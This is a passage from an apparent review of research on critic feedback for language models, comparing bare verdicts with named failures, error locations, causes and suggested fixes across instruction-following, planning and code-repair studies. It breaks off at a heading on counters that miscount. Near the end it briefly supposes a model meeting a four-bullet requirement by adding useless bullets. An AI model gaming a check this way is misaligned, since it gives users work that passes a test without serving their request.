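Newer models soon made the original puzzles too easy for this kind of test. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering, on these puzzles. On its first attempt, o1-mini solved 96% of 220 colouring problems from the earlier research. On Blocksworld, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones.

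They then put the models in a loop with sound checkers on harder problems. They did not compare different messages or include a resampling control, and they acknowledge that they cannot know how o1 used the criticism. But its success rate on a single attempt, p, sets a limit on what resampling could have achieved: at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of the problems in k independent attempts. In this table, the limit treats each round as one attempt:

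| Task for o1-preview | One attempt | Rounds | Limit for resampling | With the checkers' feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, at least 20 moves | 23.6% | 7 | 85% | 98.2% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a grid) | 12.7% | 7 | 61% | 43.6% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 64% | 10 | almost 100% | 94% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 10 | 65% | 65% |
| Trips to ten cities | 4% | 4 | 15% | 15.5% |

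o1-preview clearly exceeded the limit only on Blocksworld. Its single-attempt rate there is uncertain because it was measured on 110 problems, but even a true rate of 30% would put the limit at 92%. Something in the loop other than repeated guessing probably helped, and Blocksworld is also where GPT-4 gained most from seeing its errors. The smaller o1-mini exceeded the limit on travel planning, where ten rounds raised its success rate from 1.7% to 41.1%, while resampling would have reached about 15% at most. In both cases the models saw their earlier drafts as well as the criticism, so these figures do not show how much a yes-or-no verdict alone would have achieved.

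A direct comparison using more recent reasoning models favours detailed feedback. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, had three models plan missions for groups of machines such as trucks, drones and robotic arms. A program tried to turn each plan into a safe set of movements. When it failed, the full system reported the cause, such as the broken rule and the tasks under way. Another version gave the models the same opportunities to revise but reported only that an error had occurred.

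| Model | Error message only | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 58.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0% | 76.4% |

Each figure covers 140 runs, but these were 28 missions repeated five times, so they provide less evidence than 140 different missions would. The gains also varied greatly by setting. In two household settings, the models succeeded in at least 90% of runs with the bare message, so detailed feedback could add little. In a setting where two trucks had to deliver objects to a robotic arm, detailed feedback raised GPT-5's success rate from 30% to 85% and Qwen3.7-Plus's from 0% to 95%.

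Repairs in the truck missions were not always easy or local, because fixing one fault could break another requirement. In Dai and colleagues' main example, the trucks would collide where their direct routes cross. After a report of the collision, the model sends one truck on a detour that takes too long to meet a 20-second deadline. After a second report, it changes both routes so that the trucks use the same stretch of road at different times. GPT-4 faced the same difficulty in graph colouring, but here the model found a plan that satisfied both requirements.

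## Why does locating the failure matter more as requirements multiply?

In the truck missions, a repair that prevented a collision could make a truck miss its deadline. Each extra requirement is one more that a draft can fail to meet or a revision can break.

### The cost of starting again

Suppose a model meets each of m requirements independently with probability p. A fresh draft then meets all of them with probability pᵐ, so resampling takes 1/pᵐ drafts on average to produce one that passes.

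Now suppose a critic names the failures, and the model repairs them one at a time without disturbing the rest. The first draft has m(1 − p) failures on average. If each repair also succeeds with probability p, each failure takes 1/p revisions to fix, and the average number of drafts is:

$$1+\frac{m(1-p)}{p}$$

With p = 0.7, the two methods compare as follows:

| Requirements | Chance that one draft passes | Average drafts, resampling | Average drafts, repairing one failure at a time |
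|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 34% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 12% | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3% | 35 | 5.3 |

Each new requirement multiplies the average number of drafts needed for resampling by about 1.4, but adds less than half a draft to the average for repair. With a limit of five drafts, resampling would succeed 47% of the time on six requirements, and repair 85%. On ten requirements, those rates would fall to 13% and 58%.

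A model that gets only a verdict can also keep its old draft, but it has to work out what to change. Suppose one of six requirements is unmet, the model picks one at random to work on in each revision, and working on the unmet one fixes it 70% of the time. The model needs about 8.6 revisions on average (6/0.7), compared with 1.4 if the critic names the failure. With ten requirements, it needs 14.3 with only a verdict and still 1.4 with a named failure. Real models can do better than a random guess when the fault is easy to see, such as a missing title, so this calculation overstates the value of naming the failure.

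### Repairs that break other requirements

The arithmetic so far assumes that a repair leaves everything else alone. If each revision also breaks a met requirement with probability b, the number of failures falls by only p − b per revision on average, and the number of revisions after the first draft becomes:

$$\text{revisions}\approx\frac{m(1-p)}{p-b}$$

With six requirements and p = 0.7, this gives 2.6 revisions when b is zero, 9 when b is 0.5 and 18 when b is 0.6. Once b reaches p, each revision breaks as many requirements as it fixes on average, and the loop can finish only by chance.

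The value of b probably rises with the number of requirements, because a revision can break more of them. Suppose each revision has a 5% chance of breaking each requirement that the draft already meets. When one of six requirements is unmet, a revision breaks 0.25 on average, well below the 0.7 it fixes. When one of 20 is unmet, it breaks 0.95, and the number of failures would rise until it hovered around six of the 20. On a long enough list, even a critic that names every failure correctly could leave the model breaking requirements as fast as it fixes them.

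A program can limit the damage by keeping a revision only if it fixes its target and breaks nothing. If fixing the target and breaking nothing are independent, each revision then succeeds with probability p(1 − b). With b at 0.5, meeting six requirements takes about 5 revisions instead of 9. But this rule rejects some repairs that have to make the draft worse first, as in graph colouring, where recolouring one vertex can force a change to its neighbour.

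Divide-Verify-Refine has a looser rule and keeps any revision that fixes the requirement it targets, even if it breaks two others. Each success resets the count of attempts, so the published algorithm would never stop if fixing the length always removed a keyword and restoring the keyword always broke the length limit. Zhang and colleagues built their instructions to avoid such conflicts.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) also avoids conflicts, using only 15 of the 25 requirement types in IFEval and never combining pairs that could clash, such as a character limit and a paragraph count. Users don't screen their requests for such conflicts. A series of yes-or-no verdicts would look the same whether a task was impossible or merely hard. If the critic names each unmet requirement, a conflict becomes visible because the same two requirements keep alternating,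 and a program could then stop and ask the user which one matters more.

### One failure at a time or all at once?

If the language model tries to fix every named failure in the same revision, the simple model predicts an average of 2.5 drafts for six requirements and 2.9 for ten, compared with 3.6 and 5.3 if it fixes one per revision. The language model can also look for a change that addresses all the failures together. However, it must then handle several demands at once, as it did when it produced the failures, and a larger edit may break more of what already worked.

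Existing experiments do not settle whether a critic should report only the first error or all of them. GPT-4 scored similarly on Blocksworld with either kind of feedback, but this result is of limited help because the moves of a plan come in a fixed order, unlike most written requirements.

When requirements depend on each other, the order of repairs matters. Adding a missing keyword can push a text over its word limit, so it makes sense to add the keyword before fixing the length, which may otherwise need fixing twice.

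### The search argument

A formal version of the case for locating errors comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They use it to justify Critique-GRPO, a method for training models with written criticism. Their problem has a hidden solution of L steps, and each step comes from a set S of possible steps. The number of attempts a learner needs depends on what it hears after a wrong answer:

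| Feedback | Attempts grow in proportion to | With 10 options and 6 steps |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | \|S\|ᴸ | 1,000,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | \|S\| × L | 60 |
| Position and correct step | L | 6 |

A bare "incorrect" rules out only the sequence the learner just tried. Locating the first error also shows that every earlier step is right, so the learner can keep those steps and try other options at the faulty one until the reported error moves to a later step. With |S| options per step, this takes at most |S| attempts per step, so the total grows linearly with the length of the answer instead of exponentially.

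A learner that guesses at random gets each step right with probability 1/|S|. Substituting 1/|S| for p and L for m in the earlier formulas gives |S|ᴸ drafts for resampling and about |S| × L for repair.

The result assumes exactly one correct sequence, a finite set of steps, a reported position that is always right, and a learner that explores the options uniformly. Language models break the last assumption because they guess much better than random. At p = 0.9, six requirements take 1.9 drafts by resampling and 1.7 by repair, so the exponential growth hardly matters. Most writing tasks also have many acceptable answers. The theorem therefore fits hard problems with long answers better than short texts with a required number of bullets.

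Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues took the framework from *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which combines two older ideas. Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2023 testing agents on how well they learn from written feedback instead of numerical scores. Russo and Van Roy introduced the "eluder dimension" in 2013 to measure how hard it is to learn from scores. It is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which no action's score can be determined from the scores of the earlier ones.

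Xu and colleagues replace the earlier scores with feedback. In their setting, a hidden hypothesis η about the task determines both the feedback f and the score r, and the learner never sees the score. A "verifier" gives a penalty ℓ between 0 and 1 when a hypothesis disagrees with the feedback O on an action. A new action a depends on earlier actions a₁ to aₙ, within a tolerance ε, if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ satisfies:

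$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i,O,\eta)\big]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2\;\Rightarrow\;|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon$$

Here ℓ^min is the lowest average penalty any hypothesis could get on the same feedback. The left side is small when η explains the feedback that η′ would produce almost as well as the best hypothesis does. The right side then requires η and η′ to give the new action nearly the same score. The "transfer eluder dimension" is the length of the longest series in which no action depends on the ones before it, for some tolerance of at least ε. Informative feedback shortens the series by ruling out more hypotheses at a time. One example from Xu and colleagues is feedback that reveals which constraints an answer satisfies.

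The guarantees assume that the learner knows what score each hypothesis implies, that it has a verifier, and that the true hypothesis fits the feedback at least as well on average as any other. If the feedback also distinguishes between hypotheses that imply different scores, learning from it is never harder, by this measure, than learning from scores alone.

The transfer eluder dimension can be infinite even when the problem is easy because the feedback states the best action, so it is not a lower limit on difficulty. Xu and colleagues also point out that nobody can estimate it directly for a language model. And the theory concerns a learner that has to discover what the task requires, whereas a user's instruction states the requirements and the model doesn't know how well its draft meets them. The theory supports the general mechanism, but it gives no reason to expect a millionfold gain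 from naming a missed word limit.

### How well does the arithmetic fit real models?

When Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B one requirement at a time, it met 90.5% of them. If its success on each requirement were independent of the others, it would have met all the requirements in about 55% of the longest instructions, which had six, but it did so in 25.3%.

| Requirements | All-pass rate predicted by independence | Observed all-pass rate | Success per requirement that would explain it |
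|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 62.5% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 50.1% | 84.1% |
| 5 | 60.7% | 35.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | 54.9% | 25.3% | 79.5% |

The other three models also fell short by more than half at six requirements. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, should have reached 76% and reached 35.9%.

Differences in difficulty between instructions cannot explain this, because they would make successes cluster together and raise the all-pass rate above what independence predicts. More likely, a model meets each requirement less often when it has others to meet.

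Harada and colleagues tested this by giving models the same writing tasks with one to ten requirements and the same programming tasks with one to six style rules. They first predicted the all-pass rate by multiplying the success rates for requirements given alone. Averaged over six models, this prediction was off by 34 percentage points at ten writing requirements. When they instead multiplied the success rates for requirements given together, the error fell to 2 points. In programming, it fell from 31 points to 1. So failures are close to independent, but p, the chance of meeting each requirement, falls as the list grows. GPT-4o met 94% of requirements given alone and 85% when it had ten. At 85% each, it would meet all ten 20% of the time if successes were independent, and it actually did so 21% of the time.

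The fall in p may occur because models lose track of long lists, or because the task becomes harder. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that most benchmarks cannot separate the two, because all the requirements apply to the same text and each one limits the ways to meet the others. Harada and colleagues' programming tasks provide the clearest example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when it had five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. One of the other rules required a licence notice, and its long legal text gives a model many more chances to write an overlong line. Harada and colleagues did not test whether this caused the drop.

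To remove such interactions, Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini copy meaningless text while replacing certain words with others. Each rule covered one word, so following one never made another harder. The model could follow about 37 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, or about 18 when every word needed replacing. Models therefore have a limit even when requirements don't interact. But even the lower figure is far above the six to ten requirements at which much stronger models have trouble in ordinary writing, which suggests that interactions cause much of the trouble there. The comparison is loose, because swapping a word is easier than planning a text.

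Forgetting still plays some part. Kutomanov's review describes MMMT-IF, a test in which requirements accumulate over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 points on average. Naming an unmet requirement also reminds the model of it, without repeating the others. That may bring p for the repair closer to its value for a single requirement, which would help most when the list is long.

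The simple model predicts the results of repeated attempts poorly. If Llama-3.1-8B's drafts were independent, at least one of five would pass 77% of the time at six requirements, but resampling reached only 36.3%. Single repairs with p at 79.5% should succeed about 96% of the time within five drafts, but the full version of Divide-Verify-Refine reached only 49.2% from a cold start. Zhang and colleagues also found that allowing more than five trials added little. Like Mistral-7B with its commas, Llama-3.1-8B probably repeats its mistakes, whether it starts afresh or revises. The arithmetic therefore helps explain why the advantage of naming the failure over giving a verdict usually grew with each level in their experiment, but it doesn't reliably predict how often either method works.

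### Newer models and longer lists

Recent models can follow much longer lists of rules before they start to break some. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same: a range for the word count, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and each all-pass rate (the share of essays that met every rule) comes from 160 essays.

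| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Here too, the pass rate falls faster than it would if models failed each rule independently. Under that assumption, Claude Sonnet 5's result with 10 rules predicts a 77% pass rate with 40, which is higher than its actual rate. The shortfall is even larger than this comparison suggests, because the added rules were all word rules, which Eliav considers easier than the five fixed rules. Some of Gemini 3.5 Flash's failures had another cause. When the rules came as prose or a table, it sometimes returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

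An essay that fails a 40-rule test may still follow nearly all the rules. If failures are independent, Claude Sonnet 5's 23.8% rate of meeting every rule corresponds to about 96% success per rule, or an average of one or two missed rules per essay. A yes-or-no verdict would leave the model to find the missed rules among the 40, while naming them would remove that search. This is a prediction, because Eliav did not test feedback.

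In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 required words. When all 500 were required, the best model included 68% of them. Because that figure counts each requirement separately, the share of reports meeting all 500 would have been essentially zero. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored the same reports and found that 24 versions of the models followed between 6.7% and 68.9% of the 500 instructions. According to Kutomanov's review, reasoning models such as o3 stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of instructions and then dropped quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

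These figures are already dated. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reran the test with newer models and found a tenfold improvement within about a year. The older models in the rerun began to miss instructions when given more than 100.

The number of requirements is only part of what makes an instruction hard. Kutomanov's review includes AgentIF, which uses instructions from real agent applications. They average 11.9 requirements, many of which are conditional or involve tool use, and the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. In AdvancedIF, experts wrote conversations with up to 20 criteria each, and GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of the conversations. The two benchmarks tested different models and used different judges, but the size of the gap suggests that the kind of requirement matters at least as much as the number.

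### Does checking get harder too?

Naming the unmet requirements in a long list helps only if the critic can still find them. Su and colleagues broke down their results by the number of requirements, from two to ten. With GPT-4.1, neither NSVIF nor the plain judge showed a clear trend in accuracy. This makes sense for NSVIF, because a word counter works the same way however many other checks run alongside it. But with only 820 items spread over nine levels, a small decline could have gone unnoticed.

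Harada and colleagues' results seem to contradict this at first. When GPT-4o judged whole answers against five requirements, it rated 81.5% of them as meeting all five, while rule-based checks found that 57.4% did. With ten requirements, it rated 65.7% as meeting them all, while the true rate was 21.3%. Its overestimate grew from 24 percentage points to 44.

But the number of faulty answers also nearly doubled. If the judge accepted every correct answer, it also accepted about 57% of the faulty ones at five requirements and 56% at ten, so its ability to spot a bad answer hardly changed. It made more mistakes because it had more bad answers to judge. Su and colleagues avoided this effect by keeping correct and faulty answers roughly balanced. On long lists, then, a lenient judge does more damage even if it gets no worse at judging, because most of the drafts it sees need another revision and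 it accepts more than half of those.

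## How much should the message say beyond naming the requirement?

Zhang and colleagues' models did better when the name of the failed requirement came with detailed messages and stored examples, but a message can be detailed in several ways. Most of the evidence about which kinds of detail help comes from program repair, where tests, compilers and simulators can supply each kind.

Ding (2026), in *Executable but Wrong*, gives an example from Strudel, a language for writing music as code. A user asks for a kick drum on every quarter of a cycle, but the model's program contains the instruction `late(1/8)`, which delays every kick by an eighth of a cycle. A critic that names the failure reports that the kicks are off the grid. It could also add any of these:

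| Addition | In the music example |
|---|---|
| Measured error | The kick starts at 1/8, and the nearest permitted times are 0 and 1/4 |
| Place | The text `late(1/8)` |
| Failing example | The first kick in the loop |
| Cause | A timing instruction shifts every kick |
| Proposed change | Delete that instruction |

### A full report and its parts

Ding's system, StruSpec, runs the program and checks its tempo, timing, pitch range and number of notes. Its report gives the broken requirement, the measured error, the offending note and the code responsible, along with the requirements the program already meets. Ding tried it on 600 faulty programs. Each model had three attempts at each program, with either this report or a general failure message without these details. GLM-5.2 repaired 5.2% of the programs with the general message and 16.0% with the report. DeepSeek V4 Pro repaired 4.3% and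 19.2%.

These rates are low partly because 142 of the programs had specifications that referred to instrument tracks the programs did not contain, so they could not pass the check. Ding later collected 192 new requests without this problem, and 67 of the resulting programs ran well enough to show a musical fault. With up to eight attempts, GLM-5.2 repaired 17 of these 67 with the report and none with the general message. DeepSeek repaired 12 with the report and 1 with the general message.

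The general message did not name the broken requirement, so these gains include the value of naming it. In a second experiment, Ding tested two of the details, the offending note and its place in the code. Ding inserted a single fault into each of 600 programs and gave the model one attempt at each repair. The model repaired 85.0% with neither detail, 83.7% with the place, 82.7% with the note and 84.2% with both. Neither detail helped, probably because the faults were easy to find. In another of Ding's experiments, a few fixed rules repaired all 936 faults of this kind without a model.

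The report's benefit does not seem to come from repeating the requirements. When Ding put a correct formal list of them in the prompt before the first draft, the success rate across four models fell from 23.2% to 18.7%. Yuan's list helped, but it was short and in plain language, while Ding's was in a technical format that the models had to translate back into music.

### A failing example and the rule it breaks

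A failed test usually gives the model an input, the output its program produced and the correct output. This message is detailed but does not name the requirement, so the model has to infer the general rule from one case and may write a patch that handles only that case.

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of message with one that presents the same failure as a violation of a general property. For a program that finds a number's prime factors, one such property is that the factors multiply to give that number. A program that returns only 2 for the input 4 violates it.

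On hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, 28.1% of the first programs were correct. After one revision, this rose to 32.0% when the message gave an ordinary failed test and to 36.2% when it stated the property the program had broken, so stating the property roughly doubled the gain. Some of the improvement with either message may come from the second attempt itself, because there was no control in which the model tried again without feedback. This doesn't explain the difference between the messages, since both allowed one revision. But a property can call the model's attention to something it missed in the problem statement, as well as to the fault in its program.

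He and colleagues also tested whether the failing example should be simple. They collected many failing inputs for each bug and chose the shortest, the longest or one in between. Averaged over three models, the shortest input did best on all six sets of problems. It beat the longest by 4.1 points on the easy contest problems, 1.8 on the hard ones and less than a point on the other four sets. Choosing a short example is therefore an easy improvement, but even the longest produced more than half of the gain on every set.

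The full system, presented at ICML 2026, combines properties with short examples. *PGS* reports a bug-fix rate 1.4 to 1.6 times that of the strongest debugging methods, with the same limit of five revisions. Much of this advantage may come from finding more bugs, because the system generates 64 new test inputs in each round. Among HumanEval programs that had failed the benchmark's hidden tests, the ordinary tests led to repairs of 23.1% and the full system to repairs of 53.8%. Feedback from the hidden tests themselves would have led to repairs of 76.9%.

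### The place of the fault

A failed test does not show which line of the program is wrong. For *FLARE*, Yao, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict the faulty line, using the code and the probability that the original model had given to each part of it. The top prediction was right 67% of the time. They then tested GPT-4o-mini with the predicted line, the test results or both, allowing up to five revisions:

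| Feedback | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None, first program | 44.0% | 36.2% |
| Predicted line | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| Test results | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Both | 54.9% | 58.5% |

Adding the line to the test results raised the success rate by 4.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 4.7 on BigCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with a set of 175 problems, so the gain there is only eight problems and could be chance. BigCodeBench is more than six times as large, so its gain is more convincing. Unlike Ding's inserted faults, these were the model's own mistakes, and the model had more trouble finding them without help.

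A wrong prediction can lead the model to revise a correct line, so Yao and colleagues also tried a revision for each of the ten most suspicious lines in each round and kept the best one. This raised GPT-4o-mini's scores to 65.1% and 69.7%, compared with 58.3% and 59.5% when it made ten revisions per round using only test results. Part of the difference may come from the greater variety of revisions that ten different lines encourage. On LiveCodeBench, writing ten fresh programs and keeping the one that passed the most tests reached 63.4%, and the full system could write up to five times as many programs.

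In some tasks, giving the location helps little unless the message also lists what is allowed there. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested two models in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The basic message reported only that a command was not permitted. A message with the location, the rejected command and the commands permitted at that point worked much better, but the location without the permitted commands was not enough. Whether the information was written as prose or as labelled fields made little difference.

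### Explaining the cause

Accurate tool output can still be hard for a small model to interpret. In *RTLuminate* (Ardakani, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models write code for digital circuits. The system simulates a correct reference circuit and extracts rules from its behaviour, such as "if input a is 1, the output must be 1". When a design breaks some of these rules, the model that wrote it summarises the failures in plain language, then uses the summary to revise the design.

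They compared this with simpler messages on 156 problems. For each problem, the model wrote five designs and could revise each up to five times.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 12.2% | 25.6% |
| Verdict only | 16.7% | 39.1% |
| Broken rules, unsummarised | 20.5% | 43.6% |
| Simulation and compiler errors | 21.8% | 44.9% |
| Summary of the broken rules | 28.2% | 51.9% |

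For the larger model, a yes-or-no verdict produced about half the total gain. With both models, summaries of the rules scored about eight points higher than the unsummarised rules, although they contained no new evidence. That difference is 12 or 13 problems per model, or about 1.5 standard errors, so the agreement between the two models is stronger evidence than either result alone. The summary also gave the model an extra step to reason about the failure, and Ardakani and colleagues did not test how much that step would have helped without the rules.

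The rules come from a correct circuit, so they can reveal much of the answer. In the paper's main example, the output should be 1 whenever any of three inputs is 1, and the three violated rules together specify exactly that. Someone designing a new circuit would have no correct circuit to extract such rules from.

A critic can also look for the cause of a failure in the model's reasoning. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues had models find loop invariants, statements that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. Verification tools need them to prove the program correct. In one example, the model's invariants were true but too weak for the proof. When told only that they were insufficient, the model replaced a valid invariant with an invalid one.

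Li and colleagues' system, LORIS, instead has the model write out its proof and uses a solver to check the steps. Here the proof inferred that a counter j equals m + 1 once it is greater than m, which does not follow. After a message about this step, the model added the missing upper limit on j. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 problems, compared with 414 and 409 for two systems that use counterexamples. The systems also differ in other ways, so these results do not show how much explaining the cause helped. LORIS failed on some problems because the model weakened or deleted the invariant in response to a correct diagnosis.

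### Proposing the change

Of all the additions, a proposed change leaves the model the least to work out. Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, simulated several styles of user feedback for ten code models. They shortened each programming problem to one sentence, leaving out important details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then played the user, with access to the full problem and a correct solution, and gave feedback on up to five programs. The table shows the average share of tests passed on three sets of problems:

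| What the model received | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problem, its own criticism | 3.4% | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| Short problem, rewritten with more details | 28.9% | 18.3% | 69.3% |
| Short problem, one sentence of feedback | 27.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Short problem, a paragraph of feedback | 38.1% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Short problem, wrong lines and suggested code | 42.8% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
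| Full problem, no feedback | 33.5% | 69.9% | 71.4% |

Feedback of a paragraph did better than a sentence on all three sets, and suggested code did best on two. But the feedback had to supply missing parts of the problem as well as identify faults, and a longer message has room for more of those parts. Some of the gain therefore comes from learning what the task requires, as with RefineBench's checklists. Messages with suggested code were also less reliable. On LiveCodeBench and ClassEval, 77% to 79% of them were right about whether the program was correct, compared with 92% to 96% of the paragraphs.

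*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of different levels of detail. A model inserted four types of error into each of the answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics. One error, for example, replaced the software library name pandas with numpy. A second model then revised the answer after receiving a message that stated only that something was wrong, identified the problem, or explained how to fix it.

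| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The percentages are the share of revisions that removed the error, according to a model judge that agreed well with human reviewers. Each extra level of detail added about three points for Gemini 3 Flash, which repaired most errors without help. For Qwen3-8B, identifying the problem added 6.4 points over the bare verdict, and explaining the fix added another 14.9. Telling a small model that the library is wrong may not be enough for it to find the right one. The researchers tested the two middle levels on only 400 of the 2,000 altered answers, so the three-point steps are uncertain.

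### Does the model use what the message contains?

A message can help even if the model doesn't use its content, for example by prompting a more careful second attempt. A good control would keep the message's form and length but replace its content with something irrelevant.

A Stanford student project, *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?* (Yucheng Yao, 2026), tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on number puzzles similar to the Game of 24. The model repaired 38 of 800 failed answers when given a correct report of the error and 30 when given a report from a different failed answer, a difference that could easily be chance. Fresh attempts solved 55. The result resembles GPT-4's on the Game of 24, but it may not apply to larger models or to tasks with easier repairs.

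*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) gave small code models a faulty program with either facts from a test run or a placebo, which was generic diagnostic points in a matching format. The placebo did not work as well as the test facts, which were the most effective addition when the faulty program had to stay in the prompt. This is better evidence that code models use the content of a message.

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) applies stricter controls to theorem proving. One replaces the proof checker's message with one about a different problem, and another also matches the two messages for length and broad type of error. For DeepSeek-Prover, the matched replacement was identical to the correct message on 37 of 137 problems, so this control would underestimate the value of correct feedback. This overlap also means that many of the checker's messages contain nothing specific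 to the proof.

The form of a message can matter even when its main content stays the same. In *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), models revised translations differently when a critique was shortened or reorganised but kept the same score and main recommendation. The study had no versions of equal length, so it cannot separate the effect of directness from that of brevity.

### Why good feedback can still fail

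*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far models could improve with nearly ideal guidance. GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution to explain what was wrong with each attempt, while a filter hid the final answer in its feedback. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, had up to ten rounds on nine tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and arithmetic.

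This guidance worked much better than a bare verdict. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems with the guidance and 46.6% when told only "the answer is wrong". On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 96.5% and 85.9%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so a model that never repeated a wrong answer would need at most four attempts. The models often chose options again after the feedback had ruled them out.

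But even with the best guidance, every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by applying all the accurate feedback. The best models remained 15 to 25 points below that score on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. For the two Claude models, an automated review attributed 63% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the task, to a failure to apply clear and accurate feedback. The researchers call this "feedback resistance", but the category covers both ignoring a correction and lacking the skill to carry it out. On multiplication with unfamiliar rules, for instance, no model exceeded 20%.

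The researchers found no clear link between this problem and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Repetition was part of the cause, since scores improved when the system generated 25 answers at a time and discarded any the model had already tried. Even then, the models did not reach their targets.

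Don-Yehiya and colleagues seem to reach a more optimistic conclusion. Besides the altered answers, they tested 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. Giving the models the user's feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are less certain than those for the altered answers because the judge's chance-corrected agreement with human reviewers was 0.24, compared with 0.81. The researchers also left out feedback that expressed a personal preference, such as asking for a vegan version of a recipe.

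The two studies' findings are consistent, but their baselines differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the improvement over having no feedback, while *Feedback Friction* measured how far models fell short of responding perfectly to it. Both found that feedback produced large gains but left some failures unfixed. In the real conversations, 11% of the issues remained for the larger model and 47% for the smaller one. The smaller model gained more points because it had more failures to fix, but it resolved only about 36% of the issues it would otherwise have missed, compared with about 63% for the larger model.

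The tasks also required different kinds of work. Many of the altered answers needed only a local fix, such as restoring the name of a library. In *Feedback Friction*, the model had to solve a problem it had already gotten wrong, and knowing which step was wrong did not always help it work out the next step.

The evaluation method can also hide the benefit of feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared answers written using the content of a user's feedback to answers written from scratch. An automatic scorer chose the answers written with feedback in 48% of cases when it was given the feedback and 19% when it was not. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such results to the scorers. They examined altered answers where Gemini 3 Flash had removed the error only when given feedback. A stronger model still chose the corrected version only 54.6% of the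 time, and often favoured improvements in style instead.

Stronger models may now use more of the feedback. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove whether pairs of programs behave identically, and a verifier reported errors in their proofs. The share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7% across all models and from 54.5% to 97.5% for Claude Opus. The gains are measured from the first response to the final proof, so they include the benefit of extra attempts.

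## What goes wrong when the check is mistaken or too narrow?

A critic loop can make an answer worse even when the model follows the critic's feedback exactly. In the fashion example, the bullet counter might miss bullets typed as dashes and report that a correct draft has none. If the user had also asked for a friendly tone, the list of requirements might omit it, so no tool would check it. Or the model might reach four bullets by adding two useless ones, which meets the requirement but makes the text worse.

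### Counters that miscount

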